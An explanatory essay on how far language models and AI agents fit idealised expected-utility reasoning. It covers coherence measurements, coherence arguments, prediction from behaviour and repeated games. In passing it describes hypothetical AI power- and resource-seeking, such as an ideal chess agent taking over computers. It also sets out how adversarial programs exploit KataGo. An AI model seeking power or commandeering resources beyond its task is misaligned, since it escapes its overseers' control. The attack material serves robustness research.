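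*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely choices follow expected utility, rather than counting violations. In its model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*α* × its expected utility), with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an agent with *α* = 0 picks at random, one with *α* = 5 picks the better option 73 per cent of the time, and one with *α* = 20 picks it 98 per cent of the time.

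Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and bets on coloured balls. He varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. For GPT-4o on insurance claims, *α* fell by about 25 for each one-unit rise in temperature (90 per cent interval 7 to 52). He found no clear change for Claude on the same task, but the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of 36 or more, so it might have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. He found an effect in two of the four combinations of model and task. Helzner warns against ranking models by *α*, because its value depends on the task and on his statistical assumptions.

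### Consistent errors and random errors

Giving different answers to the same question is a different problem from always giving the same wrong answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by splitting error into squared bias and variance, as in the café example. Here the variance comes from differences between runs of the same model. The paper calls variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". "Variance share" is a less confusing name, because the ratio doesn't measure coherence in the sense used in decision theory. For example, a model that always has credence 0.6 in both a claim and its negation is incoherent, yet has no variance.

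Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question nine times in ten and otherwise picks B. With squared errors, variance accounts for 90 per cent of its error, because its usual answer is right and its mistakes are lapses. If it instead picks B nine times in ten and the right answer once, variance accounts for 10 per cent. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version of this split between bias and variance for multiple-choice questions, and report similar patterns with the squared version.

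The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, generally with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the variance share was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions. These questions were also harder, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split each question's runs at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs had a substantially higher variance share but similar accuracy.

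Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as its random errors shrink. For example, if squared bias falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, variance accounts for two-thirds of the error instead of half, even though the variance has halved.

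What the bias in these experiments represents is also unclear. Hägele and colleagues compare it to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question may just have a false belief, and a model that answers at random may still have goals. The researchers accept that their tasks had well-specified targets, and they expect bias to dominate if developers train capable models towards the wrong objective.

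Random errors are also easier to remove than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If bias and variance start out equal, averaging four answers cuts variance's share of the error from 50 to 20 per cent. They point out that averaging is often impossible for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't take back its first attempt.

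### Does longer reasoning make models more coherent?

The results on reasoning seem to disagree:

| Study | What differs | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | Reasoning on or off | Compliance with axioms | Higher with reasoning |
| Potash | Length of reasoning on the same question | Gap between related probabilities | No detectable effect |
| Hägele and colleagues | Length of reasoning on the same question | Variance share of errors | Higher in longer runs |
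| Hägele and colleagues | Reasoning budget set by the user | Variance share of errors | Slightly lower with a larger budget, except for Sonnet 4 |

Some of these differences are easy to explain. A little reasoning can help a lot even if further reasoning adds little. A larger budget also differs from an unusually long run. A model may write more on a particular run because it has made a false start, in which case the extra length didn't cause the problem. A larger budget for every run could still help by giving the model time to find and correct mistakes.

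Potash's findings are harder to reconcile with those of Hägele and colleagues, because both studies compared longer and shorter reasoning on the same question. If longer runs give more erratic answers, the gaps between related probabilities should tend to grow too. Potash found correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 within questions, none clearly different from zero. But he had only three wordings per question and summed the reasoning tokens from all the calls in each comparison, which could hide the effect of one long run. He also tested newer models and measured the size of the gaps, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured a variance share, which can rise even when variance doesn't. The findings are compatible, but Potash's result is a reason not to assume that longer reasoning makes every kind of answer less consistent.

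Comparisons between models don't settle the question either. The two most coherent models in Potash's study used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they also differ from the others in training and developer.

### Which departures limited resources explain

Errors caused by limited resources should increase with difficulty and decrease with extra computation. Much of what Potash found fits the first prediction. On his artificial problems that stated every probability, every model's average gap was at most 0.055. His hardest problems described the sources only in words such as "almost always", and their main claim was true only if several linked claims were all true. On these, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A gap of 0.80 is the difference between 50 and 69 per cent. The same two models had gaps of only 0.08 and 0.11 on simpler problems that also used words, so turning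 words into numbers was not the main difficulty.

Tak and colleagues found that models improved when they reasoned first, which fits the second prediction. The higher variance share on longer tasks also makes sense if small random errors accumulate from step to step.

DeepSeek's persistent errors are harder to explain this way. They were larger on problems that stated every number, and DeepSeek used far more reasoning than any other model. On one of Potash's problems, it had to work out what share of batteries would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly. It instead gave the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, about 67 per cent, although its answers to the component questions implied 60.5 per cent. It answered the matching question about fast charging correctly, so it could do the calculation.

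Position bias is the hardest departure to explain by the limits of a finite agent. Models failed to treat two identical portfolios as equal, although this is about the easiest comparison there is and they got every choice between a clearly better and a clearly worse portfolio right. Always taking the first of two equal options is a sensible way to save effort, but a model that lets position outweigh a real difference can end up with the worse option. A user can correct for this by asking twice with the order reversed. The models' reaction to a clearly worse third portfolio is similarly hard to explain, since they could already recognise that it was worse. Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias causes this reaction too, but the two scores have a correlation of only about 0.24 across their twelve models.

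These experiments don't identify the cause of position bias. Habits learned in training and the requirement to answer with a single token are both plausible explanations. Testing the same menus on models that reason before answering would help separate the two.

Other departures come from people's decisions about how to train or run the model. A user who sets a high temperature makes the model's choices more random. Tak and colleagues suggest that the model sells at low prices because training it to be helpful may have taught it to offer fair prices instead of pursuing its own interests. If they are right, giving the model more time to think wouldn't raise its prices.

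## What idealised models can predict about AI agents

Language models depart from the ideal in ways that limited resources only partly explain, so the ideal agent describes them poorly. It may still be useful as a limit on what real systems could achieve, or as a forecast of what more capable AI agents will be like. We could also treat it as an approximation if we knew how much a real agent's choices might differ from it.

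### The ideal agent as a limit

A Carnot engine is an imaginary engine that turns heat into work with no friction or other waste. If it takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives off heat at 300 kelvin, it turns half of the heat it takes in (1 − 300/600) into work. No real engine running between these temperatures can do better, whatever its design. An engineer whose engine turns 35 per cent of its heat into work can therefore improve it by at most 15 percentage points.

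Bensinger's *Comment on decision theory* explains that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, worked on decision theory to better understand good reasoning, not to build AI systems that follow a particular theory. He thinks that unsolved puzzles, such as how an agent should reason about actions it won't take, reveal gaps in that understanding. Engineers might use trial and error to build AI systems that reason well, much as evolution produced humans who can reason about probabilities. But without understanding good reasoning, they couldn't predict which designs would work or trace failures to their causes. The law of gravity doesn't specify a rocket's design but makes designing one much easier, and a theory of good reasoning would help AI engineers in the same way.

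One commenter on the post, gsastry, suggests that MIRI's interest in ideal reasoners may be based on an analogy with the Carnot engine. The commenter sees no obvious reason why advanced AI systems wouldn't fit the analogy, but can imagine "kludgy" systems whose behaviour would be very hard to understand through decision theory.

The ideal agent sets a limit of this kind, because no agent with the same evidence, options and goals can choose an option with higher expected utility. In the earlier sampling example, an agent that drew one sample was right 58 per cent of the time and an ideal agent 70 per cent, so more thinking could add at most 12 percentage points. This limit is harder to calculate than Carnot's, which requires only two temperatures. To calculate it, we need the ideal agent's utilities, its evidence and everything that follows from that evidence. In chess, for example, nobody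 knows whether White can force a win, so we can't tell exactly how far the best programs are from perfect play.

Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, more than a century after the first practical steam engines. Developers may likewise build powerful AI systems before anybody has a good theory of ideal reasoning. Probability theory and game theory helped people design AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but you don't need logical induction to understand how AlphaGo works.

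In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a reason not to rely on trial and error. They describe an experiment in which an algorithm tried out circuits to find one that produced an oscillating signal. In a simulation, it would have found an ordinary oscillator, but on real hardware it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. An AI system could also meet situations its designers never imagined, so Soares and Fallenstein want a theoretical reason to expect good decisions there. Nobody could run their ideal procedure on a computer, but it would define what practical methods are supposed to approximate.

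*Decision theories as heuristics* focuses more on practical methods. It points out that AI systems, like people, will have to use heuristics, which are rules that usually work well but don't guarantee the best choice. In the later discussion, its author argued that we can compare heuristics by how well they perform, without knowing the ideal. Others replied that we don't yet know what the heuristics are approximating, or how closely. The author is right about a game like Go, where we can count wins. But in a situation nobody has tested, we have no results to compare, so we need some account of what a good decision would be.

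### Which ideal?

An idealised limit is less useful if people disagree about what it is. Soares and Fallenstein describe cases in which evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices, and argue that both theories sometimes recommend the wrong choice.

In one case, an AI agent that invests in shares assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can perfectly predict the agent finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The message explains all this.

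An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal that has already happened. We can compare their average losses:

- The agent that pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so it loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average.
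- The agent that refuses loses only what the scandal costs it, which is 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million on average.

The causal theory does worse in another case. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost her and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is the cheaper option, so the causal agent pays. The researcher can predict this, so she releases the virus, which she would not have done if the agent were sure to refuse.

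Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent able to reprogram itself would fix only some of these problems. They accept that intelligent systems generally have an incentive to improve how they make decisions, a point they credit to Stephen Omohundro. But suppose a causal agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Before the copying, it would reprogram itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will do better. After the copying, it sees no reason to change because it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own.

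The same thing happens with the virus if the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent may be certain that she will threaten it whatever it does now. Reprogramming itself to refuse would seem to raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the change. But if it were the kind of agent that made the change, she would have predicted this from the code and never released the virus.

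Many philosophers would defend the causal agent and say that defecting against a copy is rational. If they are right, the ideal differs from the one Soares and Fallenstein are looking for. Either way, an agent can keep improving by its own standard without reaching the ideal that someone else had in mind.

### The argument that capable agents will be coherent

An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money to anyone who notices them. This suggests that AI agents will become more coherent as they become more capable. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* sets out a common version of the argument. It uses the term "dominated strategy" for a strategy that never does better than some available alternative and sometimes does worse.

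1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

People who use this argument often add that such agents are likely to pursue goals in a recognisable way, and to seek power and resources because these help with most goals.

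Thornley rejects premise 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't establish it, because the theorem implies only that an agent that violates the axioms can't be represented as maximising expected utility, not that the agent will lose anything. Money-pump arguments such as Gustafsson's are supposed to fill this gap.

The requirement that an agent can compare any two options is the hardest to defend in this way. Suppose an agent owns a car and prefers it to the same car with a scratch, but has no preference between either car and a certain boat. The agent isn't indifferent, because if the boat were exactly as good as the car, the boat would have to be better than the scratched car. The agent might swap the car for the boat and then the boat for the scratched car, and end up worse off than when it started.

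But the agent can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It would then take the boat and keep it. The agent still has no utility function that fits its preferences, yet it doesn't follow a dominated strategy in this series of trades.

The rule has two disadvantages. The agent has to remember what it gave up, which may be difficult if its memory is limited. Its choice between the boat and the scratched car also depends on whether it used to own the car, and you could object that past ownership shouldn't matter any more. A commenter on a copy of the essay on another forum thought Thornley would need a more compelling argument against the comparability requirement.

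Premise 2 is also doubtful for finite agents. Checking whether a large set of beliefs is coherent can be intractable, and an inconsistency does no harm until the agent meets a situation where it matters. Suppose an inconsistency costs an agent £1 a year, and the computation to find and remove it costs £50. Unless the agent expects to be around for more than 50 years, it does better to leave the inconsistency alone. So we should expect the most coherence where incoherence does the most harm, for example in a program that trades every day against people looking for its weaknesses.

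### Can coherence predict behaviour?

Even if the argument for coherence works, it may not tell us much about what an AI agent will do. Shah observes in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function. As AI Impacts notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an agent could have a utility function that ranks whatever actually happened above every other history. A creature that twitches on the ground all day is coherent if it wants exactly those twitches, but it isn't pursuing goals in any ordinary sense and poses no threat. So coherence alone doesn't imply that an agent will pursue goals or be dangerous.

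Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two replies. The first is that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while we want to know what is likely. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more probable without ruling any out.

Her other reply is that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes the user can't attend. An observer could explain this by supposing that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the program really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one choice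 to the next, then both the program and the people who built it have a reason to change how it chooses.

Grace compares this to two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay there, and the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we should expect the second one to move when the argument is over.

She thinks pressure towards coherence can come from the agent itself, from its makers, and from competition with more coherent agents. She expects that an agent that becomes more coherent will usually keep something close to its old preferences. For example, an agent that sometimes trades 10 blue balls for a red ball and sometimes 15 may settle on 12, but it is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. Because it no longer acts against its own preferences, it will waste less and pursue its goals more effectively.

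This is a reasonable argument for a tendency, which is all Grace claims. She points out that humans still make the choices in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure can't be very strong in every case. Her reply also requires the agent to have something like preferences distinct from its behaviour. The two diners described earlier order the same meals, but only one has inconsistent preferences, and it may be hard to tell which diner an AI system resembles.

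Predictions become easier if we limit what the agent might care about. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) recommends a similar method for people who don't know an agent's utility function, which is to look at what happens across a whole class of utility functions. Suppose only that an agent cares about how much money it has at the end and prefers more to less. Every utility function in this class implies that the agent won't pay $60 to end up with the contract it started with. If we allow utility functions that depend on the whole history, we can no longer make this prediction, because some of them rank paying the $60 first.

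Training may give us a reason to limit the class. If developers score an AI agent by its results, an agent that keeps returning to where it started will score poorly, and training will tend to remove the habit. The prediction then depends on how the developers trained the agent as well as on the theorem, and it is less reliable in situations unlike those in training.

What an idealised model predicts also depends on which options we think the agent has. An ideal agent that wanted only to win at chess would take over other computers to search more deeply, if it could. Ordinary chess programs don't do this, even though they became much better than any human, because they choose only between chess moves.

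It is harder to decide which options and utilities to assume for a language model. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* asks why these models sometimes behave like expected utility maximisers. Nearly any mind may come to behave this way once it is capable enough. Or the models may be imitating what people have written about how AI will behave, and might have behaved differently if people had made different predictions. The evidence that models comply better with the axioms when they reason first is compatible with both explanations. Training similar models on text without such predictions would help to distinguish the explanations.

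### Predictions with a margin of error

We can still predict the choice of an approximately ideal agent when one option is much better than the others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out when this is possible. They suppose an observer has watched an AI agent in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. They assume the agent has an internal model of what causes what, that the model is right about the effects of the agent's choices in the first environment, and that the agent chooses whatever the model implies is best.

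The difficulty is that several internal models may fit everything the observer has seen. In one of the paper's examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Here a recovery is worth 100 and anything else is worth 0 (the paper uses a scale from 0 to 1). The AI has learned these recovery rates:

| Patients | Share of patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure | 40% | 100% | 50% |
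| Other patients | 60% | 33% | 33% |

The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives all of them healthy blood pressure. The AI may not choose A, even though A works better for people with healthy blood pressure. The other 60 per cent may differ in ways that affect how they respond, and the AI has never seen them with healthy blood pressure.

The patients whose blood pressure was already healthy contribute 0.4 × (100 − 50) = 20 points in favour of A. If the AI believes that A would cure all the others and B none of them, A is better by 20 + 60 = 80 points. If it believes the opposite, A is worse by 60 − 20 = 40 points. Both beliefs fit the data, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

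Bellot and colleagues add a margin, λ, for an agent that is only approximately ideal. Such an agent reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than λ. The observer can therefore rule out an option only if some alternative is better than it by more than λ according to every internal model that fits the data.

Suppose the AI's margin λ is 5 points and 80 per cent of patients already have healthy blood pressure. If A cures 95 per cent of these patients and B cures 20 per cent, this group gives A a lead of 0.8 × 75 = 60 points. The remaining patients can reduce that lead by at most 20, so A is better by at least 40 and we can predict that the AI won't choose B. If A instead cures 60 per cent and B cures 32.5 per cent, A's minimum lead is 0.8 × 27.5 − 20 = 2 points. An ideal agent would still choose A, but an agent with a margin of 5 might choose either. It might also choose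 A reliably, because 2 is only the smallest possible lead and the lead under its internal model could be as large as 42.

Bellot and colleagues also consider what happens if the AI's beliefs about the first environment are slightly wrong. In their original example, A was at most 40 points worse than B, and B at most 80 points worse than A. If the AI's probabilities can be off by a total of 0.1, these figures rise to 55 and 88. Watching the AI in more environments can narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that something about the patients has changed, and the AI doesn't know how either, the observer can't rule out either treatment, however much past behaviour they have seen.

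The margin λ suits an agent that can find every option but has trouble telling similar values apart, not one that can't find the best option. The contestant who skips 82,717 gives up £95, so λ would have to be at least 95 to allow for this mistake. If P differs from NP, a small margin can't hold for every problem either, because Dagum and Luby's theorem implies that any efficient program will then lose more than 10p on some £1 bets. Anyone using λ to predict an AI agent would therefore have to measure it separately for each kind of problem, including hard ones.

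Small errors can also add up. An agent with a margin of 5 might accept 25 trades in a row that each leave it 4 points worse off. It would then have lost 100 points, although it would have reliably refused to give up 100 points in a single trade.

### When a small limit overturns an ideal result

In games, a small departure from the ideal can completely change the result. Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times, and both know when it will end. In each round, a player gets the following points:

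| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If both players are ideal, neither will ever cooperate in equilibrium. Suppose somebody did. Then there would be a last round in which it happened, and a player who cooperated in that round could have gained a point by defecting instead. She wouldn't have lost anything later, because both players were going to defect from then on, giving her 1 point per round, and she can always get at least that much by defecting. So she would have done better to defect, and the players weren't in equilibrium. Both players therefore defect in every round and get 100 points each, although they would have got 200 each by always cooperating.

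Now suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. If one of them instead defects first in round *k*, she gets 2 points in each earlier round, 3 points in round *k*, and at most 1 point in each later round. Her total is at most

2(*k* − 1) + 3 + (100 − *k*) = *k* + 101.

Her total is highest if she waits until round 100 to defect, which earns her 201 points instead of the 200 she would get by following the cooperative rule. A player who overlooks differences of 1 point in 200 may therefore stick to the rule, and two such players can each earn twice as much as two ideal players. But players who overlook such small differences could also defect throughout, so their cooperation isn't guaranteed.

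Limits on memory can have the same effect. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its move, and its state and the other player's move together determine its next state. The cooperative rule needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

To gain the extra point, an automaton has to cooperate 99 times and then defect. The other player makes the same move every time, so the automaton has to count the rounds using its own states. If it returned to an earlier state by round 100, it would repeat the same moves and cooperate in that round too. It therefore needs at least 100 states. With fewer, the best it can do is defect in round 99, which gives 200 points, no more than cooperating throughout. If both players are automata with between 2 and 99 states, full cooperation is an equilibrium.

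Larger automata can count to 100, but Neyman's theorem shows that they can still cooperate in almost every round if the game is long enough. The players begin with a random sequence of moves that each must repeat later, which uses up the states they would need to count the rounds. Anyone who repeats it incorrectly faces defection for the rest of the game. An automaton that can repeat any sequence of *k* moves needs at least 2ᵏ states, one for each sequence, so twenty moves are enough to occupy about a million states. Playing and repeating the sequence takes up only a small part of a long game, unless the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published related results in 1994.

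The theorem shows that the ideal result is fragile, but it doesn't predict that AI agents will cooperate. An automaton with 100 bits of memory can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, enough for a separate state for everything the other player might have done in the first 99 rounds, so it can follow any strategy that an ideal player could. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory could do the same in a game of up to about 67 million rounds. For real AI agents in shorter games, an error margin is a more plausible reason for cooperating than a shortage of memory.

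### Can a weaker observer find a stronger agent's mistakes?

Shah suggests that if humans could notice a failure of coherence in a superintelligent agent, the agent could notice it too. We should therefore expect powerful agents to look coherent to us. A similar argument applies to mistakes in general. If you could tell which of a stronger chess player's moves were mistakes, you could play better than she does. So perhaps you should treat her as an ideal player, even though you know she isn't one.

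This is good advice for someone who judges individual moves by her own understanding of the game, because a beginner who thinks a chess champion has made a mistake is usually wrong. But a weaker player may know something useful about a stronger one that takes no greater skill to know.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise they get nothing. The program predicts the person perfectly. She doesn't understand how it works but knows it predicts well, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, since anything higher would leave it with nothing. She gets $9 and the program gets $1. Writing 1 is the program's best reply once she has decided on 9, but she could exploit the program because she could predict that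 it would make the best reply.

Go provides an example with real mistakes. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues began training programs to beat KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The programs learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. One of them won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo defends it too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 out of 15 games with it, without help from a computer during play.

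An observer who treated KataGo as an ideal player would have predicted its games well against most opponents but very badly against these attackers. The attackers could win without understanding Go better than KataGo, because they could try one strategy after another against the same fixed program and steer the game towards positions it handled badly. Anyone who can run a fixed AI model as often as they like has the same advantage.

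Shah's argument may work better for an agent that can learn from its losses, which KataGo doesn't do between games. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of making Go programs harder to exploit. They trained a program on positions people had constructed to show the weakness, trained a program repeatedly against new attackers, and used a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.
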